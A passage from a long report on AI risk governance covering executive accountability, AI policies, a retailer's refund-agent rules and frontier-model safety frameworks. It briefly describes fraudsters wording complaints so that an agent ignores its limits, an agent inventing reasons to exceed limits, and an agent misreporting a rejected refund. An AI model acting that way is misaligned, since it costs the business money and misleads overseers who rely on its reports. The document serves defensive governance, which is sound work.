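The company could repair the structure by having the CISO report to the chief executive. The CISO would also join top management, take on the monitoring duty and have the right to speak to the board's risk committee without the CTO present. A dispute over the 300 engineers would then go to the chief executive, with the CISO and CTO arguing as equals. This change is cheap and quick because the company already employs everyone involved. However, someone else, such as internal audit or an outside firm, would have to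 test the security controls. The CISO would also have to monitor work on biological weapons and loss of control, and few security careers prepare anyone for that.

Alternatively, the company could leave the CISO under the CTO and appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive. The risk officer would do the monitoring and risk assessments. The CISO would keep running security but could take any disagreement to the risk officer. The CTO would need the risk officer's consent to cut the CISO's budget or pay, or to dismiss the CISO. This arrangement keeps security staff close to the engineers whose systems they protect. It costs more, and it fails if the risk officer lacks the technical staff to question what the CTO's teams report.

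A large developer should usually appoint the risk officer, because most of its worst risks go well beyond security. A small developer may have to settle for moving the CISO. In both cases the CTO still owns the risk, a board committee oversees the process, and someone independent of both executives provides the assurance. If the chief executive decides to release the model while 300 people can still copy it, that decision should be recorded in writing under the chief executive's name.

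### Choosing an executive in a company that uses AI

A deployer faces less risk from its own research department than a developer does, but its AI systems are spread across more of the business. There are arguments for and against making each candidate responsible for AI risk.

IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argues for making the CISO responsible for AI risk, because CISOs combine technical knowledge with experience of managing risk and already work with most departments. More than 85% of CISOs polled by IANS were writing AI policies or updating existing security rules to cover AI. However, IANS concedes that bias, regulation and transparency go beyond a CISO's usual work. For example, a CISO who can check whether a hiring model leaks applicants' data may not know whether it unfairly rejects older applicants.

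The CIO has more practical control. CIOs manage the systems that AI tools connect to, and often the contracts and budgets, so they can turn a tool off. But they are under pressure to get new systems running, which makes them owners of many of the risks they would be governing. A CIO also may not know about a tool that the marketing department bought with a company credit card.

A chief AI officer can look across all the company's uses of AI and notice when two departments are making the same mistake. But most of these officers have to prove that AI spending was worthwhile, and few fully control that spending. In *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (Alspach, 2026), Ryan Whelan of the consultancy Accenture says that every company needs one fully empowered executive to ensure that AI adoption does not outpace security and safety. He wants that person to talk to the board regularly,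 so that directors discuss the risks of AI alongside its benefits. The suggestion is sensible, although Accenture sells advice on such matters. But a chief AI officer who has promised the board large savings may not be the right person to warn it about the risks.

About half of organisations have a cross-functional AI governance committee, according to IANS. A committee can bring in lawyers who know employment law and managers who know the customers, but it's a poor choice for urgent decisions. If the refund agent starts paying fraudsters on a Saturday night, someone has to stop it before the committee's next meeting. Committee members can also easily assume that someone else has read the documents.

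The best arrangement is usually a committee that advises and one named executive who decides. At the bank, the chief risk officer could chair the committee and be accountable for AI governance as a whole. The head of customer service would be responsible for the refund agent's risks, and the CIO would keep the agent running. The CISO would set the agent's security requirements and could cut off its access at any time. A company without a chief risk officer could give the overall job to the CIO, as many midsize companies do, as long as someone outside IT checks the CIO's decisions.

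The head of customer service must take that ownership seriously, including for the vendor that supplied the agent. Alicia Booker-Carney warns in *FAQs Evolving Insights on AI Risk and Governance for CISOs*, the same Gartner publication as Hollis (2025), that companies tend to miss risks from outside suppliers because business owners expect the security department to handle them. The business owner should request a security review before signing a contract, and tell the other departments if the vendor suffers a breach or changes what it provides.

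### Blame without authority

Many CISOs complain that they will take the blame for AI decisions they had no power to stop. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports that experts advise matching a CISO's authority to their accountability. Erwin (2026), the CISO of the cloud company Fastly, makes the argument from experience in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*. One team may own the vulnerable software and another the affected servers, while a third has to respond to the attack.

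In Fastly's survey, 73% of organisations said the CISO was ultimately accountable for a breach. IT operations helped manage incidents at 69% of organisations, and cybersecurity teams did at 64%. The organisations split evenly on whether ownership was clear, with 43% on each side.

Half of the organisations that Fastly classed as "AI-first" lacked clear accountability, compared with 23% of the others. The AI-first organisations also took longer to recover from an incident, 6.8 months compared with 3.9. Fastly sells security products, and its figures don't show that unclear accountability caused the slower recoveries, because companies that rely heavily on AI also have more complicated systems to repair and give attackers more AI to exploit.

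In response to the pressure on CISOs, 94% of the companies surveyed had changed their policies on CISO liability. Some involved the board more or defined the CISO's role more clearly, while others concentrated on legal protection. Erwin points out that legal support does not fix vulnerable systems. He suggests that boards ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to deal with a known risk, and who accepted the risk if the company put off the repair.

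CISOs stand to benefit from this argument, and it has limits. Erwin himself accepts that they should answer for the risks within their remit. A lack of authority would not have excused Joe Sullivan at Uber, because the jury convicted him of concealing a breach rather than of failing to prevent one.

However, executives do risk being scapegoated. *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover* (2019) examined what happens to CIOs after a breach. In a summary on a London School of Economics blog, its researchers describe boards dismissing executives to distance the company from the incident, and warn that this is only symbolic if the company does nothing to prevent the next one. With AI, it is hard to predict who will be blamed. In *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, Gaetano (2026) found that studies differ, pointing to the CTO, the vendor or the board.

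Hollis, writing for the research firm Gartner, advises CISOs to lead the cybersecurity part of AI governance and insist on a say in the rest, but to refuse to lead or take sole responsibility for the whole. That is good advice at a large company with lawyers, risk managers and a chief AI officer. At a company with 200 employees, if the CISO refuses, nobody may do the job. A small company that gives its CISO the whole job should therefore also give them the power to delay a launch and a budget for legal advice on matters such as discrimination.

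### Does the CISO's reporting line affect security?

Most CISOs report to the head of IT. TechTarget's *Why the ideal CISO reporting structure is highest level* argues that this is dangerous because the CIO can veto the CISO's work and control their agenda. The two jobs can also have conflicting goals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Can the CISO Reporting Line Reveal Intel on Data Breach Causation?* gives the example of a CIO who wants to collect as much valuable data as possible, which leaves the CISO with more to protect.

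Forrester's *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs* goes further and claims, based on the firm's own data, that CISOs who report to the chief executive run better security programmes. The reporting line may not be the reason, because a company that takes security seriously is likely both to promote its CISO and to fund the programme well. According to Sweeney's *Majority of CISOs now hold executive level titles IANS reports*, CISOs with executive-level titles are twice as likely to report to business leaders as those at vice-president level, so it's hard to separate the effect of the reporting line from that of rank.

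Academic studies come closer to testing the question, but they mostly measure financial results. Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, analysed companies in the S&P 1500, an index of small, medium and large American companies, from 2016 to 2020. Gao measured their awareness of security by counting security-related words in executives' presentations to investors. Companies whose executives used more of these words tended to have lower operating income in the next quarter, but the link was weaker where the CISO reported outside IT. This slightly supports making the CISO independent of IT. However, CISOs reported outside IT in only about 230 of the 12,979 quarterly observations, and Gao excluded the IT industry, which is the closest to AI development.

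South Korea bars the CISOs of large financial firms from also serving as CIO. *Impact of Security Management Activities on Corporate Performance* (2025) compared independent CISOs with those who held both jobs, using data from 545 Korean companies. According to *The ROI Paradox*, a summary by the security vendor Cisoteria, independence was linked to higher sales only at companies that also had a formal security management system. Sales are a poor measure of how well a company resists intruders.

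The studies that do count breaches examine factors other than whom the CISO reports to. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) cites research on universities that found fewer breaches where IT decisions were centralised. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found fewer breaches at companies whose chief executives had IT expertise, in a sample from 2005 to 2017. These are correlations, but they suggest that whether the people in charge understand the systems and can control them may matter as much as whom the CISO reports to.

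In *From Oversight to Resilience*, Varghese and Bui (2026) describe the existing evidence as limited. They are using the cybersecurity sections of companies' annual reports, which the SEC has required since 2023, to compare CISOs' reporting lines with how well companies respond to incidents. Their study may provide better evidence, but they have not published results.

Moving security out of IT can also go wrong, as it did at Equifax. Years before its huge data breach in 2017, the credit bureau had its security chief report to the legal department instead of the CIO because the two executives did not get along. The company kept this structure even after both were replaced by people who did not have that conflict. According to Krebs on Security (2018), IT and security rarely communicated, which left serious gaps in the company's security. Equifax later had its CISO report to the chief executive.

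The case for an independent CISO therefore rests mainly on the obvious conflict of interest rather than on proof that independence prevents breaches. If a company separates the CISO from IT, security and IT should still meet, share records of their systems and agree on who fixes what.

### Signs of a bad allocation

A director can check whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI risk by picking one AI system and asking executives who could switch it off tonight. If the CIO and CISO name each other, the company has not decided who is responsible. If everyone names a committee, the director should ask who chairs it and how to reach that person at short notice.

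Records of past disagreements are even more useful. A company that uses AI widely will have put off some repairs and launched some systems despite objections. If no executive's name appears beside those decisions, nobody accepted the risk, and the CISO will probably be blamed if something goes wrong. It's also a bad sign if the CISO usually hears about new agents after they have started work, or if the person responsible for monitoring has never delayed a launch.

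Directors should be suspicious when all their information about a system comes from the executive who wants to expand it. They can ask to meet the monitoring executive alone, and find out who sets that person's pay. The Code also suggests anonymously surveying staff about whether they feel comfortable raising concerns, and checking whether they use the internal reporting channels. If a developer has thousands of employees and a channel receives no reports in a year, it is more likely that staff don't trust the channel than that nothing has gone wrong.

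## Writing and enforcing an AI policy in a company that uses AI

Executives responsible for AI risk need a policy that states what employees may do and whom to ask. An instruction to "use AI responsibly" is little help to an employee who wants to paste a contract into a chatbot, or to an engineer deciding how much money an agent may pay out. The company also needs software that stops people and agents from breaking the most serious limits.

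### Frameworks to start from

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* divides the work into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and training. *Map* means working out what each system is for and whom it could affect. *Measure* means testing the system and tracking its performance, and *Manage* means deciding which risks to deal with first and responding when something goes wrong. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI adds twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions, according to Dhiman, and companies pick the actions that suit them.

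NIST is now replacing the framework. A notice attached to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) says that a July 2025 White House plan directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment, titled "SI Risk Management Framework". SI stands for "super intelligence", which several US agencies now use instead of "AI". The draft keeps the four functions, so a company that built its policy around them should not have to start again.

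ISO/IEC 42001 describes a *management system*, the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to plan, check and improve its AI work. The company must assess its AI risks, decide how to treat each one, and document why it chose its controls. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, covers the effects of AI systems on people and society.

Financial firms have more detailed material. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) draws on 230 control objectives from the Cyber Risk Institute, a coalition of financial institutions that also supplies sample controls and evidence. The objectives cover a whole firm and do not prescribe what a particular chatbot needs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI. The framework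 (OCC, 2026) covers sixteen components, including permitted uses, risk tiers, human approval, vendors and internal audit. A bank can use it to see what an examiner may ask about.

These documents overlap a great deal. Dhiman recommends keeping one set of controls and evidence for all of them, because companies that treat each as a separate project end up with conflicting inventories and risk registers. A small retailer could reasonably use NIST's four functions as a checklist and borrow individual controls from ISO. The company still has to choose the largest refund an agent may pay, because a framework meant for every industry cannot specify that amount.

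### Listing the AI in use

A company first has to find out which AI it already uses and record each use in an inventory. Each entry should name the business owner, the supplier, the data the system reads, what the system can change and the people it affects. The inventory should list uses rather than models because, as Cuneo and colleagues point out, the same language model can power an assistant that only reads records or an agent that alters them, and the two need different rules.

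Purchase records don't show free chatbots or the AI features that suppliers add to software the company already owns. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) recommends checking network traffic, browser data, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. A short staff survey can find tools that leave none of these traces, if managers promise not to punish honest answers.

An incomplete inventory also causes legal trouble. If a customer sues, the company may have to preserve prompts and outputs as evidence, and it can't preserve records in a tool it doesn't know about. Companies with high-risk uses in the EU will also need the inventory before their delayed duties begin. ComplexDiscovery describes the inventory as the slow part of preparing for those duties.

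### Sorting uses by risk

The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by whether their purpose appears on a list. NIST's approach is to judge how likely and how severe the harm would be in the system's actual setting. A deployer needs both. It should check the legal lists first, because a high-risk use in law stays high-risk however confident the company feels, and then judge everything else by its likely consequences. A simple scheme might look like this:

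| Tier | Typical uses | Main rules | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Drafting internal text, summarising public documents | Approved tools only; no customer data or trade secrets | Nobody, once the tool is on the approved list |
| Medium | Customer chatbots, coding assistants, agents that make small and reversible changes | Security and privacy review, testing, logs, human approval above a set limit | The business owner, with the CISO's agreement |
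| High | Hiring, credit decisions, agents that move large sums or alter critical systems | Impact assessment, legal review, independent testing, a person who can overturn each decision | The executive accountable for AI governance |
| Prohibited | Reading employees' emotions, uses that the law bans | None | Nobody |

An *impact assessment* of the kind ISO/IEC 42005 describes covers effects on customers, employees and the public, not just on the company. It specifies the thresholds at which a use needs closer study, who must approve the result and when to review it. An ordinary risk register can miss harm to outsiders. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects good applicants over 50 does them serious damage, but it would score low as a business risk because it may cost the company almost nothing until one of them sues.

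Teams that want quick approval have a reason to describe their projects as low-risk, so somebody other than the applicant should confirm the risk tier. The company should recheck the tier whenever a system gains data or permissions. A chatbot that gives shop opening hours is low-risk until it gets access to customers' orders, which it can leak.

### Approving a use

For each tier, the policy should name an approver and a deputy and set a deadline for the decision. The deadline is easy to overlook, but if a medium-tier approval takes three months, a sales team with a quarterly target will probably use its own account instead.

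The applicant should have to explain what the system is supposed to achieve and how to tell whether it has worked. Cuneo and colleagues also want applicants to compare the agent with a credible alternative, such as ordinary software or a service run by people. This comparison is useful because a simpler option may be enough. A retailer that wants faster refunds on unopened items costing under $20 may need only a fixed rule in its order system, which fraudsters can't manipulate with persuasive messages.

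Testing has to cover the whole system with its real connections and controls, because a supplier's test scores for the underlying model do not show whether the company's agent reads the right database. Cuneo and colleagues use the evidence to rate each safeguard as sufficient, partly sufficient, absent or "not yet demonstrated". The last category is useful because companies often buy a monitoring product and assume it has solved the problem.

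The paper's method connects a company's goals and legal duties to specific technical controls, but the paper illustrates it with a fictional bank and acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions. Much other advice on AI policy, including the tiers above, hasn't been shown to do so either.

### Conditions for suppliers

Most deployers cannot inspect the model they are buying, so they depend on contracts and settings. In *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, Great Gu, who is responsible for information security in China at the consumer health company Haleon, lists questions that ordinary vendor reviews tend to miss. A buyer should ask whether the vendor trains models on customers' data, how it keeps each customer's data separate, how long it keeps prompts and outputs, and whether the buyer can change that period. If the buyer deletes a document,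 the vendor should also delete its *embeddings*, the numerical representations that an AI system uses to search the text.

The contract should also require notice before the supplier changes the model. An update can alter an agent's behaviour even when the deployer has changed nothing, so the deployer needs time to repeat its tests. A small company may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, unless it can negotiate alongside other customers. It can still decide which data to send and which optional features to turn off.

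Suppliers often answer such questions by producing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An accredited body issues it, usually for three years, with a surveillance audit every year. The certificate shows that auditors found the supplier's management system met the standard. This is somewhat useful, since a supplier with no process for handling AI risks should fail the audit.

The certificate does not show that a given product is accurate, secure or lawful. Dhiman explains that the standard governs the organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. A supplier could identify a bias problem, record it properly, decide to accept it and still keep its certificate. Certification also does not replace the checks that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Buyers should check that the scope printed on the certificate covers the product they want,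 and ask for that product's test results.

### Limiting what agents may do

Agents need tighter rules than chatbots because they act before anyone has read their output. On May 1, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance devoted to agents. TechInformed reports that the agencies warn companies not to give agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and advise starting with low-risk tasks.

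The agencies' central advice, as quoted in the newsletter TinyFish, is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For a company deploying an agent, this means asking what happens when the agent gets something wrong and how quickly someone can undo it.

Cuneo and colleagues use the term *operating envelope* for the actions an agent may take and the conditions under which it must hand over to a person. They recommend enforcing the most important prohibitions outside the agent wherever possible. An engineer can write "never refund more than $100" in the agent's instructions, but a cleverly worded message from a customer may cause the model to ignore them. If the payment system rejects every refund above $100 from the agent's account, the limit holds even then.

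Each agent also needs its own account with narrow permissions, and a named person who is responsible for it. An agent that uses an employee's login has all of that employee's permissions, and investigators cannot tell afterwards which of the two acted.

### A retailer's refund agent

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. It receives 200 requests a day. Of these, 180 are for $100 or less and average $40, which makes $7,200 in a normal day. The other 20 are for larger amounts. The policy for this agent could fit on one page:

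| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tier | Medium, because mistakes cost money but the retailer can correct most of them |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| May read | The customer's orders, delivery records and earlier refunds |
| May do | Refund an item once, to the original payment method |
| May not do | Change addresses or payment details, issue gift cards, open other customers' records |
| Spending limits | $100 per refund without approval; two such refunds per customer in 30 days; $12,000 a day in total |
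| Human approval | Refunds from $100.01 to $500, a third refund within 30 days, or a claim that conflicts with the delivery record |
| Outside the agent's authority | Refunds above $500, which staff handle from the start |
| Log | Request, evidence, rule applied, amount attempted, amount paid, approver; kept for 180 days |
| Shut-off | Automatic if the daily total reaches $12,000, the log stops, or money goes to the wrong account; any duty manager or the CISO can also stop it |
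| Restart | The head of customer service and the CISO must both agree, after finding the cause |

The daily limit caps the total loss from many small refunds. Suppose fraudsters discover which wording persuades the agent and make 1,000 claims of $99 each over a weekend. Every claim is below the $100 limit on each refund, so without a daily limit the retailer could lose $99,000. With one, the agent stops after paying $12,000 and stays off until two people restart it. Until then, honest customers wait longer because their requests go to staff.

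The threshold for human approval depends on how many claims staff can check properly. If checking a claim takes six minutes, 20 claims a day take two hours. Lowering the threshold to $25 might send staff 130 claims a day, which would take 13 hours. Unless the retailer hired more people, staff would probably start approving claims without reading them. The retailer can test for this by adding a few false claims to the queue and counting how many staff approve.

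Before launch, the retailer should run the agent on past requests whose correct outcome it knows. A single accuracy score would be misleading, because if 20 of 1,000 test claims are fraudulent, an agent that approves everything scores 98%. The retailer needs separate results for the fraudulent claims and for harder cases, such as a payment that times out. An agent that retries the payment may pay the customer twice, so the payment system should recognise a repeated request for the same item.

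The log must distinguish what the agent attempted from what the payment system did. Cuneo and colleagues warn against treating an agent's own account of an action as the authoritative record. An agent might report a refund that the system had rejected, and the retailer would wrongly believe the customer had been paid.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) suggests keeping such records for 90 days in an example involving a bank's payments agent. That may be too short for a retailer, since cardholders can often dispute a transaction for up to 120 days. But the logs contain personal data, and customers may mention their health or finances when they complain. The retailer should delete the logs on schedule and limit who can read them.

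### Exceptions, incidents and review

After Christmas, legitimate refunds might exceed the $12,000 daily limit and shut the agent off every afternoon. The head of customer service could ask for a limit of $25,000 for ten days. An exception like this needs a named approver, a reason and an end date, after which the old limit returns automatically. Mavračić gives a stricter example in which a remote clinic may override a medical triage agent's rules for 12 hours if two people approve. If managers keep requesting the same exception, the rule is probably wrong.

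The company also needs a plan for incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, grouped into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The US agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but note that they may also apply to deployers. The retailer could use several almost unchanged. It would practise switching the agent off, save evidence of any incident, and confirm that the agent's limits work before restarting it.

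The agencies' definition of a *control incident* is too narrow for a deployer's policy. It covers significant actions that break the operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. This would include a refund agent that invents a reason to exceed its limit, but not one that follows instructions a fraudster hid in a complaint. The retailer's plan should cover both cases, since it would lose the same money in either.

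How companies should divide responsibility for AI failures is still unsettled. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the duties of developers, deployers and users among the work still to do. Until those duties are clear, the retailer's contract should state who investigates a failure and how quickly the supplier must hand over its records.

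ISO/IEC 42001 calls for continual improvement, so the policy needs regular reviews. A company might review high-tier systems every six months and low-tier tools once a year. A new model, a new permission or a serious incident should trigger an earlier review. Legal deadlines belong in a separate schedule that lawyers can update, because EU lawmakers have changed when the AI Act's duties apply more than what the duties require.

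### How much AI use escapes the policy

Many employees ignore rules about AI or have never heard of them. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the security vendor UpGuard in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools, 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms, and 52% had received no training on using AI safely. UpGuard sells products that address these risks, so its figures may be too high, but even if the true rate of unapproved use were half what it reported, most large companies would have employees using unapproved tools.

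The best-known evidence on the consequences comes from two annual studies of data breaches, which the Ponemon Institute carried out and IBM sponsored, analysed and published. IBM sells security products that the results tend to favour. IBM's *13% of Organizations Reported Breaches of AI Models or Applications* (2025) covers breaches at 600 organisations between March 2024 and February 2025. The 2026 study covers 602 organisations over the following year.

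| Finding | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| No AI policy, or one still in development | 63% | 68% |
| Security incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Of those with such an incident, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Strict approval process before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |

The first row does not show some of the progress. According to ComplexDiscovery, the share of organisations with no policy fell from 41% to 35%, while the share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%. The share with a finished policy fell from 37% to 32%. The two studies used different samples, so these figures do not show that any individual company abandoned its policy.

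Every organisation in both studies had suffered a breach, so the studies cannot show whether companies with AI policies have fewer breaches than companies without them. They do offer weak evidence about access controls, which determine who and what can use a model and its data. In 2026, 60% of all the organisations did not apply such controls to their AI models and data. If that figure and the 92% for organisations with an AI incident measure the same thing, about half of the organisations without an AI incident lacked the controls. The difference is large, but part of it may come from hindsight, because a manager who has just dealt with an AI breach is more likely to describe the controls as inadequate.

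Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million in 2026, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The researchers estimated these costs from interviews, not company accounts, and chose organisations by judgement, favouring those with more mature security programmes. ComplexDiscovery notes that margins of error do not apply to such a sample. The rise in shadow AI incidents from 20% to 43% is harder to dismiss, though some of it may be due to companies searching for them more closely.

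The 2026 study also included a new question on whether governance and security teams coordinated their work on AI, and only 19% of organisations reported that they did. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* quotes IBM's warning that a lack of coordination could lead to conflicting policies and slower responses. At the retailer, the governance team might approve the refund agent only to read orders, while the security team, unaware of that limit, gives it access to the whole customer database.

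### Why bans push AI use out of sight

Some companies ban public AI tools. The case against bans rests more on reasoning than on direct studies. Employees still face the deadlines that made the tools attractive, and they can easily photograph a document and use a chatbot on a personal phone. The company's network logs then show less AI use, even if just as much confidential data is leaving the company.

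Bans also discourage people from reporting mistakes. An employee who pastes customer records into a forbidden chatbot has a strong reason to keep quiet, just when the company needs to find out what leaked and ask the vendor to delete it.

In 2023 the British Cabinet Office issued an emergency notice telling civil servants not to put sensitive data into generative AI tools. Staff across Whitehall were already using the tools for policy drafts and correspondence, according to Salahuddin and colleagues, so the notice came too late to protect any sensitive data they had already entered.

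Gu thinks a written ban is necessary but not enough. The company must also be able to detect risky use, know which of its data is sensitive and control the tools it has approved. It should first provide an approved tool good enough that most staff have no reason to use others. It can then block the riskiest alternatives on company devices and avoid punishing employees who promptly report accidental leaks. A strict ban still makes sense in narrow cases, such as when a vendor trains on customers' data or a laboratory's computers have no internet connection.

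### What the frameworks leave out

The published frameworks also give the least help on shadow AI. In July 2026, Salahuddin and colleagues identified ten causes of failure in how public bodies govern AI and cybersecurity. These causes include missing rules for buying AI, overloaded security teams, exposure to suppliers, and a "governance vacuum" in which no department is responsible for staff use of AI. Salahuddin and colleagues also describe a "speed asymmetry", in which an employee can adopt a new tool in minutes while a government may take years to change its rules.

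The paper then rates five frameworks, including NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the leading cybersecurity standards, on whether their coverage of each cause is full, partial or none. All five were rated "none" for shadow AI. The paper found no requirement in any of them to detect unapproved tools or keep a register of permitted uses. The frameworks mostly assume that an organisation chooses its AI through official channels and then manages what it chose.

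The overall finding is plausible, but the ratings are matters of judgement, and some look too harsh or mistaken. The paper credits NIST's framework with an "Explain" function it lacks. It also places a ministry whose staff use consumer chatbots outside the scope of ISO/IEC 42001, whereas Dhiman lists customers of AI among the roles the standard covers. NIST's framework does call for organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems, and a conscientious company would include the unapproved ones, though it would have to work out for itself how to find them.

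Private companies can change their purchasing rules faster than governments because they don't need legislation. But their employees can adopt new tools just as quickly, so the same gap between policy and use appears. Even a company that has fully implemented a framework should check its network and expense records for unapproved AI.

### Policies that software can read

A written policy can stop matching the settings in the software it is supposed to govern. For example, somebody might raise the refund limit in the payment system without updating the policy, or change the policy without updating the system. Mavračić proposes avoiding this with *policy cards*, structured files that both people and software can read. Each card covers one AI system in one setting and contains the system's permissions, duties, exceptions, logging requirements and performance targets.

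The central part of a card is a list of rules that allow an action, deny it or send it to a person for review. In the banking example, the agent may make a payment of up to £2,000 if the customer has passed identity checks, the fraud score is below 0.70, the device looks trustworthy, and the customer has paid the recipient before. A person reviews any payment of £1,000 or more to a new recipient. The system refuses any payment from a customer who has failed the identity checks, or to anyone under sanctions.

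A program called a validator can block the launch of an agent whose card is incomplete or contradictory. Each version of the card has a number, so an auditor can see when someone raised a limit. The auditor can also run old transactions through the rules to check whether the agent obeyed them. For the refund agent, this would be far quicker than comparing a policy document with thousands of log entries by hand.

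But a card can pass the validator and still leave some cases uncovered. If a low-risk customer wants to send £500 to a new recipient, or £5,000 to a familiar one, none of the three rules that Mavračić prints allows the payment, denies it or sends it to a person. These are selected rules, and the full card may cover both cases, but the validator's listed checks do not include a search for such gaps. Companies should add a final rule that denies anything the other rules do not cover.

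The validator also requires each card to cite NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, but one citation of each is enough to pass. A citation shows which requirement the author had in mind, but someone still has to check whether the system meets it. The example's target for broken rules is also loose, at 1% of payment attempts. The retailer's agent handles about 6,000 requests a month, so the same target would allow 60 violations a month.

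Mavračić describes agents that check whether an action complies with their own cards. This may reduce ordinary mistakes, but it is a poor defence against an agent that misreads the rule or follows an attacker's instructions. The payment system should apply the limits independently, as Cuneo and colleagues recommend.

Some rules can't be enforced this way. Software can check whether a refund exceeds $100, but it can't reliably decide whether an agent treated a grieving customer decently or gave a misleading explanation of the returns policy. People have to read a sample of conversations to find out. A policy card also governs only the systems the company has connected it to, so it doesn't cover an employee's private chatbot account.

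## Setting safety policy in a company that builds frontier models

A frontier developer needs the same rules as any other company for the chatbots and agents its staff use. It also needs a policy for the models it trains, because a new model may have dangerous abilities that earlier models lacked. Developers usually publish this policy as a *safety framework*, which sets out the dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the executives who draft one are also deciding which commitments the state can enforce.

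### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the usual parts, and in 2026 the company had to use its strictest rule for the first time. The framework is about *severe harm*, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. The rules for hacking are:

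| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards strong enough for the greater danger |
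| Inside the company | Security controls during development, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards during development; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what they must achieve |

OpenAI pairs a risk indicator with a control indicator, as Campos and colleagues recommend, but describes both mostly in words.

OpenAI first runs automated tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it chooses in advance which scores count as warning signs. It can then order slower studies, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory work. Testers give the model the best available tools and use a version that almost never refuses a request, because a determined criminal would try to get around refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since someone may later find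 a better way to use it.

Tests of a model called Astra show why automated scores aren't enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. That score is hard to interpret because Astra may have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on it, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

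Once a model crosses a threshold, staff write a safeguards report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works and the risk that remains. For hacking, the report might have one part on criminals who trick the model into helping them and another on the model attacking systems nobody asked it to touch.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI alone judges whether it has met them.

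Some developers now have two frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices match Californian and EU law. The new framework explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The rule about halting development at the Critical level is in the older, voluntary document, so it is unclear whether California could enforce it. A CTO needs to know which promises are in which document before approving a training run.

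### Who decides whether to proceed

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members to one-year terms and makes the decision, and can do so without the group. A board committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

Other developers' published frameworks divide the work differently:

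| Company and version | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designated person |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Responsible Scaling Officer, using reports from technical teams | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Internal safety reviewers | Whichever internal governance body the company considers appropriate |
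| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| Amazon, February 2025 | The head of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel, who receive a report if a model exceeds a threshold | Senior leadership |

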